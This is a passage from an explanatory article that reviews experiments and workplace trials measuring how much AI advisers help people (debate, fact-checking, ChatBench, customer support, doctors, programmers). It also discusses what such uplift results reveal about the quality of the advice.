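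People who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two groups' overall scores did not differ detectably. If the benefit is real, it will mostly be hidden in the overall average, because the AI gets three-quarters of the questions right.

When participants had little knowledge of their own, their advantage over the AI disappeared, as Recchia and colleagues' explanation predicts, but it might have disappeared for other reasons. Anthropic's participants practised on 100 questions and saw the correct answer after each, while these participants had four questions and no feedback. The AI was also much further ahead of the people it was helping than in Anthropic's study.

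One participant's conversations did improve the AI's own performance. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 examples of each participant's questioning, told it to imitate them, and tested it on 72 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9% when it imitated this participant's long conversations. The researchers think the long exchanges simply gave the AI more chances to reconsider. If so, the participant improved the AI's advice without being able to evaluate it.

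### More time, more money and a search engine

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $17.50 per question. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking it on the web. Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4, designed to help them find mistakes in its answer.

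The suggested research questions did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who did not scored 74%. To find out whether the suggestions were at fault, Recchia and colleagues took the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and asked a specialist, for each one, which of the six suggestions would probably lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. The specialists approved only 39% of the suggestions, though every set contained at least one good one. The researchers could not have learned from the participants' scores alone that the advice was mediocre.

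When GPT-4 was wrong, searching for information often made people more confident in its answer. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, unable to follow the legal material, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

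A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without AI help, also averaged 73%. An adviser that was right three times out of four had apparently raised accuracy by about one point. The comparison is weak, because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random and an average over ten people could easily be off by eight points. But it shows how a baseline can rise without anyone becoming an expert. With a search engine and 20 minutes, people who knew nothing about surgery or Lojban did about as well as GPT-4.

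The ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Among the freelancers who had only GPT-4's answers, the standard deviation of the scores was 4 points, compared with 12 in the group without AI. If everyone had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The lower figure suggests that most of these freelancers gave the same answers, presumably GPT-4's. If so, their scores measured GPT-4's accuracy more than their own ability.

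### Judges who were always right

Some people can't answer without help but are almost always right once they have it. In debates Michael and colleagues organised in 2023, people argued about a story the judge could not read. The judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Across 154 debates between humans, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser helped the judge. But two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

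Unlike the teacher's success with the calculator, these two judges' success is good evidence about the quality of the help. They could not have known the answers beforehand, so the debates must have contained enough information for a careful judge to decide correctly. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Two judges with the average accuracy of 84% would together get 36 out of 36 right only about once in 500 attempts, although a perfect record is less surprising from the best two of up to 19 people.

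The two judges' results cannot show whether a different kind of debate would be better, because their score could not rise. The results also cannot show that debate was necessary. The judges might have done equally well with a lone adviser, in which case much of the credit would belong to their skill at questioning. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the same judges' results with debate and with a lone adviser, and a large drop with the lone adviser would be easy to see.

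Only some of the less successful judges' mistakes were caused by the debate itself. Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded every cause they could identify, so one debate could have several. In 46% of these debates, the debater defending the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument for the right answer, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Better debaters would correct the first problem, but the other two require better judging, so an average score of 84% understates how much judges could have learned from the debates.

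Researchers can rarely distinguish skill at judging from knowledge of the subject. In Engels's experiments on AI debates, more capable models were more accurate judges. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. Prior knowledge of the answers cannot explain differences in accuracy among judges who have never seen the story.

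### Fact-checking when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An average can also hide assistance that helps a lot on some questions and hurts a lot on others. In a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues therefore reported people's accuracy separately for sentences the AI fact-checker had judged correctly and those it had misjudged.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, a much higher share than unaided people got right. The researchers accepted its verdict when it was confident and concentrated on the 280 sentences where it was least sure. On those, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 72 people each. One group saw only its search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. Another also saw its reasoning and verdict.

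| Percentage of sentences judged correctly | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Showing people evidence alone raised their accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict nearly doubled the gain when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. The overall gain was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. People were following the AI closely, but the average alone could make it look as if they had ignored it.

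Showing people only the AI's evidence helped them most, but it also made their results the least informative about the AI's verdicts. The theory measures how well a recipient's results reflect advice quality by P⁺ − P⁻, the success rate with right advice minus the success rate with wrong advice. This difference is about 41 points for people who saw the verdict and 15 for people who saw only the evidence. Roughly 10 points of each difference are unrelated to the help, because the sentences that misled the AI were also harder for people working alone. Subtracting those 10 points leaves about 31 and 5. A more accurate AI would therefore have raised scores much more among people who saw its verdicts than among those who saw only its evidence.

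That comparison treats the evidence as bad whenever the verdict was wrong, but the AI might have found the right passage and misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain why evidence did no harm. With so few misjudged sentences, the experiment could also have missed a harm of several points. Their main result needs some caution too. The overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 43 comparisons. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, so one such result is not very surprising.

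Evidence stopped helping once people became more practised and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence in that verdict, now lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Earlier, the same display had made no detectable difference to the overall score. People had probably learned to find the evidence themselves, while the wrong verdicts continued to mislead them. A ceiling effect does not explain the change, because their accuracy could still have risen by 26 points.

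Effort may matter as well as practice. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues doubled people's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With this bonus, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, a gain of 3.5 points instead of 6. Chance could explain both this gain and the difference between the two gains, but the difference is in the expected direction, since people who try harder without help have less to gain from it.

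### A follow-up across nine sets of questions

Rishub Jain, one of the fact-checking researchers, went on to lead a study of a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. They dropped one set from most of the analysis because the AI answered 98.3% of it correctly, which left people almost nothing to add.

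On the rest, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority answer of three people scored 49.9%. The best method of choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that is far smaller than the study could reliably detect. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits what any such method could gain. The methods missed most of this possible gain because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

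Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

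Right answers helped these people as they had helped the fact-checkers, but wrong answers did not detectably hurt their performance. They failed most of these questions without help, so a wrong suggestion had few right answers to spoil, and the result does not mean they were better at spotting mistakes. The fact-checkers had much more to lose because, on their own, they correctly judged 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong. The second suggestion may also have been correct when the first was wrong, although the researchers noticed that people tended to focus on the first and ignore the second.

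In a different form of help, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to people, and assembled the final answer itself. This worked quite well for questions about long stories, but it got all of the few questions about deception wrong. The AI had asked smaller questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the other AI in it was behaving suspiciously. People working alone had done well on two of the three sets of deception questions, with majority answers that were right 73% and 83% of the time. Their ability could not hide the bad help here because they had no chance to ignore or repair it.

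## Experiments with people working alongside AI

An experiment that compares people with and without help measures uplift, but not how well the AI would have done alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people alone, two AI models alone, and people working with each model, all on the same 396 questions. Researchers can therefore ask how much of a good joint score comes from the person and how much from the AI.

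The questions came from MMLU, the collection Anthropic used in its sandwiching experiment. They covered maths from elementary to college level (228 questions), conceptual physics (84) and moral scenarios (84). American online workers answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers assigned the model at random and did not name it. Everyone earned $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type their own messages to the AI.

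Some participants, also chosen at random, had to answer each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat. After using the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed 11,008 of the answers, from 667 people. GPT-4o scored 71% alone and Llama scored 39%, but people working with GPT-4o scored only about six points higher than people working with Llama. Taken at face value, this means that about four-fifths of the difference between the models didn't show up in people's results. A ceiling effect can't be the main reason, because people scored 55.5% alone and so had more than 40 points left to gain.

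### Estimating ability from a few answers

Raw scores are hard to compare in this experiment because different people answered different questions. If Ana gets two out of three elementary arithmetic questions right and Ben gets two out of three college algebra questions right, Ben is probably better at maths even though their scores are the same.

Item response theory accounts for this with the logistic model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. Suppose an average person, whose ability is set at zero, gets each of Ana's questions right 80% of the time and each of Ben's 30%. The difficulty is −1.39 for Ana's questions and 0.85 for Ben's. Ana and Ben each got two out of three right, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.69. Ana's estimated ability is about −0.7 (0.69 − 1.39), which is below average, and Ben's is about 1.5 (0.69 + 0.85).

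In practice, nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so the software estimates them together with people's abilities, choosing the values that best account for all the answers. A question counts as hard if able people miss it, and people count as able if they get hard questions right. This would not work if no two people had answered any of the same questions.

Three answers are very little evidence of a person's ability, since someone with a 60% chance of getting each question right will get all three right 22% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann use a Bayesian version of the theory that also estimates how much ability varies across the group. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less evidence about that person.

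They then give each person two abilities instead of one:

log-odds of success alone = solo ability − difficulty alone

log-odds of success with AI = ability with AI − difficulty with AI

The difference between a person's two abilities is that person's uplift, measured in log-odds.

The experiment can separate knowing the subject from using the AI well because every person answered some questions alone and some with AI. Every question was also answered both ways, on average by about 5 people alone and 15 with AI. If people had only answered with AI, either ability could have produced a high score, and no statistical model could have told them apart. The questions each person got in each phase were chosen at random, so people did not systematically face easier questions with the AI.

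The solo phase always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the measured effect of the AI. A comparison group that did a second round of solo questions before using the AI showed slight fatigue, so the design may understate the AI's benefit a little.

### How distinct are the two abilities?

The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.54. If that estimate is right, solo ability accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ability with AI (0.34 squared).

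The small number of solo answers is a reason for caution. The typical standard error of a person's solo ability was 0.91, slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.85 between people, so the data are weak evidence of any individual's rank. Riedl and Weidmann rightly make claims only about the group as a whole, but the group figures also vary with the number of solo answers. Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, which would account for about 41% of the variation.

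For comparison, the correlation between rounds was 0.82 for people who did two solo rounds. The ranges around 0.64 and 0.82 overlap (0.48 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.98). A model with two abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one, both in the full data and among the people with six solo answers. However, its advantage might come partly from people differing less from each other with AI than alone, which a single ability cannot easily represent. The two abilities are probably distinct, but less so than 0.34 suggests.

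People's abilities differed less when they worked with AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI narrowed the skill gap by 59%, which is the fall in the variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. The same change is a fall of about 35% in the standard deviation, from 1.18 to 0.76. The standard deviation is in the same units as ability, so it is closer to what most readers would understand by a gap.

In a second model, which also uses each AI's accuracy on every question, ability worth 1.00 log-odds when people work alone is worth only 0.46 with AI (range 0.24 to 0.77). The correlation and standard deviations from the first model imply a lower figure, about 0.22 (0.34 × 0.76 / 1.18). The exact value is uncertain, but ability counted for much less with AI in both models.

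### Why the gap between the models shrank

The gap may have shrunk because people made up for Llama's faults with their own knowledge, or because Llama is a better collaborator than its solo score suggests. The solo scores are worth checking before choosing between these explanations, because Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in more than one way.

The scores of 71% and 39% match a test in which the model saw five example questions and then had to reply with a single letter. In another test, the model could write as much as it liked, as it does in a chat. Averaging Chang and colleagues' results over the 396 questions gives these figures:

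| Percentage correct | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one letter only | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| Model alone, free to write | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| With a person who went straight to the AI | 78 | 69 | 9 |
| With a person who answered alone first | 78 | 73 | 6 |

So 9 points of the gap disappear before anybody starts a conversation. Models often need to write out their working to solve a maths problem, and the one-letter test prevents this. On the high school maths questions, Llama scored 30% when limited to one letter and 64% when free to write.

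About half of the remaining narrowing, or slightly more, came from people getting less out of GPT-4o than it could deliver. They scored 78% with a model that scores 87% alone. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person got the question wrong even though GPT-4o always got it right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. People often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number the problem needed. GPT-4o's advice was therefore worse in these conversations than in the test, partly because of how the recipients asked for it.

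The rest of the narrowing came from people doing better with Llama than Llama did alone, mostly on moral scenarios. On those questions, Llama scored 49% alone, people scored 79% alone, and together they scored 72% to 74%, which is well above Llama's score but no better than people's own. Moral scenarios account for nearly 90% of the improvement over Llama's free-writing score among people who went straight to the AI, and about 60% among those who answered first. So the first reading, that people already knew the answers and could make up for Llama's weak advice, explains most of the improvement.

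The physics results come closest to supporting the second reading. Llama alone scored 62% on the physics questions and people alone scored 46%. Together they scored 67% or 73%, depending on whether people answered first. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between either combined score and Llama's own.

Riedl and Weidmann make a stronger case for collaboration. They report that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and that the people who gained most on those questions also tended to gain most on the others. But they counted a question as unsolvable if the model got it right no more than half the time in a test that gave it example questions and allowed only a one-letter answer. The model must have been able to solve some of these questions once it was free to write more than a letter, so this result does not show that people and AI together found answers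 that neither had alone.

Another of their comparisons avoids the problem by using the free-writing scores. On questions where both the person and the AI would probably fail alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always relying on whichever partner was more likely to be right. The range is 0.9 to 8.1 points, so working together seems to produce a real but small gain.

Most of the help probably still came from people adopting answers the AI gave them. In a pilot study with maths questions, Chang and colleagues found 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the AI. In 63 of them, the new answer was the one the AI had given. The person may still have contributed by asking a good question that led the AI to its answer. On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but that people got right with its help, GPT-4o had given the right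 answer in 49% of conversations and Llama in 43%.

Riedl and Weidmann's estimates of the uplift have also fallen, from 29 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama in an earlier version of their work to 24 and 16 in the November 2026 version.

### What strong users' results still reveal

Riedl and Weidmann point out that a ceiling effect explains part of the smaller gain for strong users. The 0.46 figure allows a rough estimate of the size of that part.

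Two people whose solo abilities differ by 1.00 log-odds might answer 50% and 73% of questions correctly on their own. If AI raises the first person to 75% and ability still counts in full, the second reaches 89%, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 14 only because both are closer to 100%. If ability counts for 0.46 as much with AI, the second person reaches only 83%, and the gap is 8 points. Of the 15 points lost, about 9 are then due to limited headroom and the other 6 to the reduced value of ability.

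Even if strong users gain little from an AI adviser, their results may still provide information about it. Riedl and Weidmann used their fitted model to simulate how often each user would change from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, with each AI. The first three columns of figures below show the helpful changes minus the harmful ones.

| Users, by solo ability | Net gain with GPT-4o (points) | Net gain with Llama (points) | Difference (points) | Wrong answers corrected with GPT-4o | Wrong answers corrected with Llama |
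|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 34.5 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% | 61% |
| Middle third | 25.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 68% | 59% |
| Strongest third | 14.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 72% | 62% |

The strongest third of participants gained less than half as much as the weakest third, but the difference between GPT-4o and Llama was almost as large for them as for the weakest third. The strongest participants had fewer wrong answers to correct but more right answers to lose, and they lost more of those with Llama than with GPT-4o.

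This does not contradict the theory, because the strongest third were not very strong. The simulated figures imply that they got about 67% right alone and 81% with GPT-4o, compared with 41% and 76% for the weakest third. With AI, everyone was on a similar part of the curve. A group that scored 95% alone would have been a much harder test. The table also depends on a model in which the advantage of GPT-4o over Llama, measured in log-odds, is the same whatever the user's ability. The researchers checked this assumption and found no sign that either AI suited strong or weak users better.

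The last two columns, which allow for headroom, show that strong users corrected about as many mistakes per wrong answer as weak users did. They seem to have been just as able and willing to use the help, but they needed it less often.

Strong users did not get better advice either. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of the AI's replies, and how well users performed alone did not predict the ratings. An AI's rating of another AI's replies is an imperfect measure. But if it is roughly right, strong and weak users got about equally good replies, and the differences in uplift between them came from what they already knew and what they did with the replies.

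### When people cannot question the adviser

Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, from experiments where people could not talk to the AI. The 1,621 participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, before giving their own answer.

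| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (% correct) | 87.7 | 81.5 | 58.2 |
| AI alone (% correct) | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| People with AI (% correct) | 91.2 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

In all three tasks, people with AI did better on average than either people alone or the AI alone. But on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people alone.

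In these results, the better people were at a task without help, the less their scores depended on whether the AI was right, so we can infer less about the advice from their scores. The gap between people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong (the sum of the last two rows) was about 17 points for book reviews, 25 for beer reviews and 39 for the LSAT. If the AI had answered 10 more questions in every 100 correctly, scores would have risen by roughly 1.7 points for book reviews and 3.9 for the LSAT. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. LSAT questions, for example, have four or more options, while a review is either positive or negative.

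On beer reviews and the LSAT, people also varied almost as much in how much they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. The score of someone who always defers depends on how good the AI is, so a single score with one AI is a poor measure of that person.

Riedl and Weidmann contrast this one-way advice, which helped only when it was right, with the ChatBench conversations, which seemed to help even on questions the AI could not solve. The contrast is plausible, because a person can ask a chatbot to explain itself or try again. But the "wrong" questions are not equivalent. Everyone in the review and LSAT tasks saw a definitely wrong answer, whereas the AI in ChatBench had failed a one-letter test and may well have given the right answer in the chat.

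They also asked whether people with AI would still beat both people alone and the AI alone on new questions of the same kind. The advantage held for both kinds of review. For the LSAT it was 4.2 points, but the range was wide, from −2.1 to 9.9, because there were only 20 questions.

### Better than whom?

In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone and better than GPT-4o limited to one-letter replies, but worse than GPT-4o when it was free to write. Whether the collaboration counts as a success depends on which comparison researchers make, both here and in the research as a whole.

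In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

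People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. In the same experiments, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

| Percentage correct | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
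|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

With the hotel reviews, AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have gained another 4 by copying its answers. With the birds, the uplift was only 9 points, but people working with the AI were more accurate than either was alone. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. The uplift was smaller for the birds because people were better at that task to begin with and had less to gain, so looking only at uplift would wrongly suggest that the AI was better at hotel reviews.

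The full collection shows the same reversal. When the AI was better alone, people improved more over their unaided performance (g = 0.74), but the pair did worse than the AI alone (by 0.54). When people were better alone, they improved less (0.46), but the pair outperformed either working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird results, because people could not have gone from 81% to 90% with an AI that scored 73% without some ability to tell when it was right and they were wrong. The hotel review results can be explained without this ability. People tend to give advice too little weight, as Yaniv's students did, and this hurts their accuracy more when the adviser is better than they are.

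The right comparison depends on the question. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge should compare doctors with and without AI. A company deciding whether to automate a task should compare a person working with AI to the AI alone. Someone who wants to know whether people and AI achieve anything together that neither could alone should compare the pair with whichever of the two performs better alone. None of these comparisons replaces the AI's own score as a measure of advice quality, and ChatBench shows that this score can depend heavily on how researchers test the AI.

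People may also do better with AI once they have learned when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. Compared with the better partner alone, pairs did somewhat better in experiments with this feedback (0.12) than in those without it (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, the same advice would look better simply because people had learned how to use it.

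The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI systems, such as image classifiers. In October 2026, the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results. The update found a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of papers. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (−0.35). The 0.53 figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

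The first figure is based on 1,955 results, but the second is based on only 171 because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Without that comparison, a small uplift in those experiments is hard to interpret.

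## Trials with professionals, students and novices

Trials in realistic work seldom have an answer key for the assistant's advice, so they measure what the job produces, such as problems solved per hour, and compare people who have the assistant with people who don't. If researchers assign the assistant at random, the comparison gives a trustworthy estimate of the uplift for the people and tasks in the trial. Explaining a small uplift takes more evidence, because it could result from little headroom, poor uptake or unhelpful advice. In workplace trials, the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains may also never have entered the trial.

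### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known workplace study and one of the oldest, followed 5,172 technical support agents at a large American software company. While an agent chatted with a customer, an AI built on an early GPT model suggested replies that only the agent could see. The company introduced it mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

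With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

Managers chose who got the AI first, so this was not a randomised trial. The company had run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the records of its control group are missing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared the 22 pilot agents who had received the AI with other agents who did not yet have it, and found gains of similar size.

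The best explanation for the top group's lack of improvement is that the advice contained what these agents already knew. The AI's developer had trained it on past conversations, marking the ones that came from top performers, so it taught novices the methods that the best agents already used. The better the AI imitated the best agents, the less they could learn from it, so their lack of improvement is compatible with very good advice. A ceiling on scores is a poor explanation, since problems per hour has no maximum. Poor uptake doesn't fit well either, since agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and by the end of the study the rate was similar at all skill levels.

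The agents also learned from the AI. When it went down, they still did better than they had before it arrived. A tester who switched the AI off for a week to get a baseline would therefore have underestimated the uplift, because the agents would have kept what they had learned.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger, randomised test. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba gave 2,895 support agents an AI that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Another 3,045 agents worked without it. All the agents, including the best, had been in the job for less than a year. Access to the AI raised the average customer rating by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, but this average combines very different results.

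| Agents with the AI, by earlier ratings | Rating before | Rating during the trial | Estimated effect of access | Chats in which they used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 | 39% |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 | 25% |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 | 18% |
| Top fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 | 18% |

The top agents apparently did not get worse advice. The AI's suggestion matched the problem type the agent finally recorded about as often for top agents as for the weakest ones. Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted how the top agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the AI seem to have spent more time in their other chats and replied more slowly. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is fairly weak (p < 0.1).

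Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Each agent had received only about 37 ratings before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that chance alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3. Some agents were in the lowest fifth because of bad luck and would have recovered anyway, while some in the top fifth had been lucky and would have slipped back.

A control group normally corrects for this problem, because unlucky agents without the AI recover too, and the researchers can subtract their recovery. Here, the lowest fifth's ratings rose by 0.80 and the estimated effect is 0.81, as if similar agents without the AI had not recovered at all. The published analysis adjusts for daily changes shared by all agents, but lists no adjustment for changes particular to each fifth. Ni and colleagues also estimate that using the AI in every chat would add 2.1 points for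 the weakest agents, lifting them from 2.2 to 4.3, above the top fifth. The gain at the bottom and the loss at the top are therefore probably both overstated. Comparing agents with and without the AI inside each fifth would show whether they are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data and found that productivity rose after the AI arrived even among the agents who had started out strongest.

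The AI had no detectable effect on how often Alibaba's customers came back with the same problem within three days. Company rules determine which solutions an agent may offer, and those rules did not change. Ni and colleagues think this is why the AI improved the conversation but not the outcome. If they are right, even perfect advice would have made little difference to repeat contacts, however skilled the agent.

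### Doctors and patients

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also tested the AI on its own, which neither support study did, and this makes the small uplift it found much easier to interpret. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. About half were fully qualified and the rest were still training in their specialty. Everyone could use the usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

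The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (range −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors could have improved by about 26 points, and the chatbot's advice was good enough to provide most of that gain. Neither a ceiling effect nor bad advice therefore explains the result, which leaves how the doctors used the chatbot. All 22 surviving transcripts show that they opened it. But they may have asked less useful questions than the researchers, who had refined their own prompt over several attempts, or they may have kept their first opinion when the chatbot disagreed. The trial can't show which explanation is right. It also can't support the claim that experts gain least. The uplift was 0.5 points for qualified doctors and 3 for trainees, but the trainees' range, from −6 to 11, is too wide to establish a difference.

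*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, used a different procedure with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% for clinicians with the usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

In both trials, unaided doctors scored about 75% and the AI about 90%. Yet with the AI's help, doctors' scores rose by 7 to 10 points in the later trial and by 2 in Goh and colleagues' earlier one. The trials used different doctors and different systems, so the comparison is not strict, but it suggests that the small uplift in the earlier trial had more to do with how the advice reached the doctors than with how good it was.

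Differences in room to improve better explain the results of a study of urgent stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. With AI support, junior specialists went from 67% to 83% correct treatment decisions, and doctors from other specialties went from 60% to 85%. Expert specialists also seemed to improve, but too little to rule out chance, which the researchers attribute to a ceiling effect. Medical students may also have more to gain than doctors. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports that students improved in a randomised trial.

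People without medical training have the most room to improve with assistance, but they do not always improve. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

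That is a loss of at least 60 points between the adviser and the recipient. Participants often left out details the model needed, and sometimes did not adopt its correct suggestions. Riedl and Weidmann found that knowing a subject and using an AI well are partly separate abilities, and these participants had trouble with both. Anyone who judged the models by their users' answers would have thought them nearly useless.

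### Experienced programmers

The most surprising result about experts comes from an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. One of them, Domenic, worked on a project that tries to recreate most of a web browser. The researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task, so they could compare each person's work with and without it.

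Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The range was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, according to the blogger Dubach. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward still believed it had saved them 20%, so their opinion of the help could not replace measuring it.

Lack of headroom can't explain a slowdown. A likelier explanation is that the AI could add little for people who knew their projects so well, while writing requests and checking the results took time. The same tools might have greatly helped someone new to the project. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) set 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide range. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, which would be unexpected if practised programmers always gained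 least.

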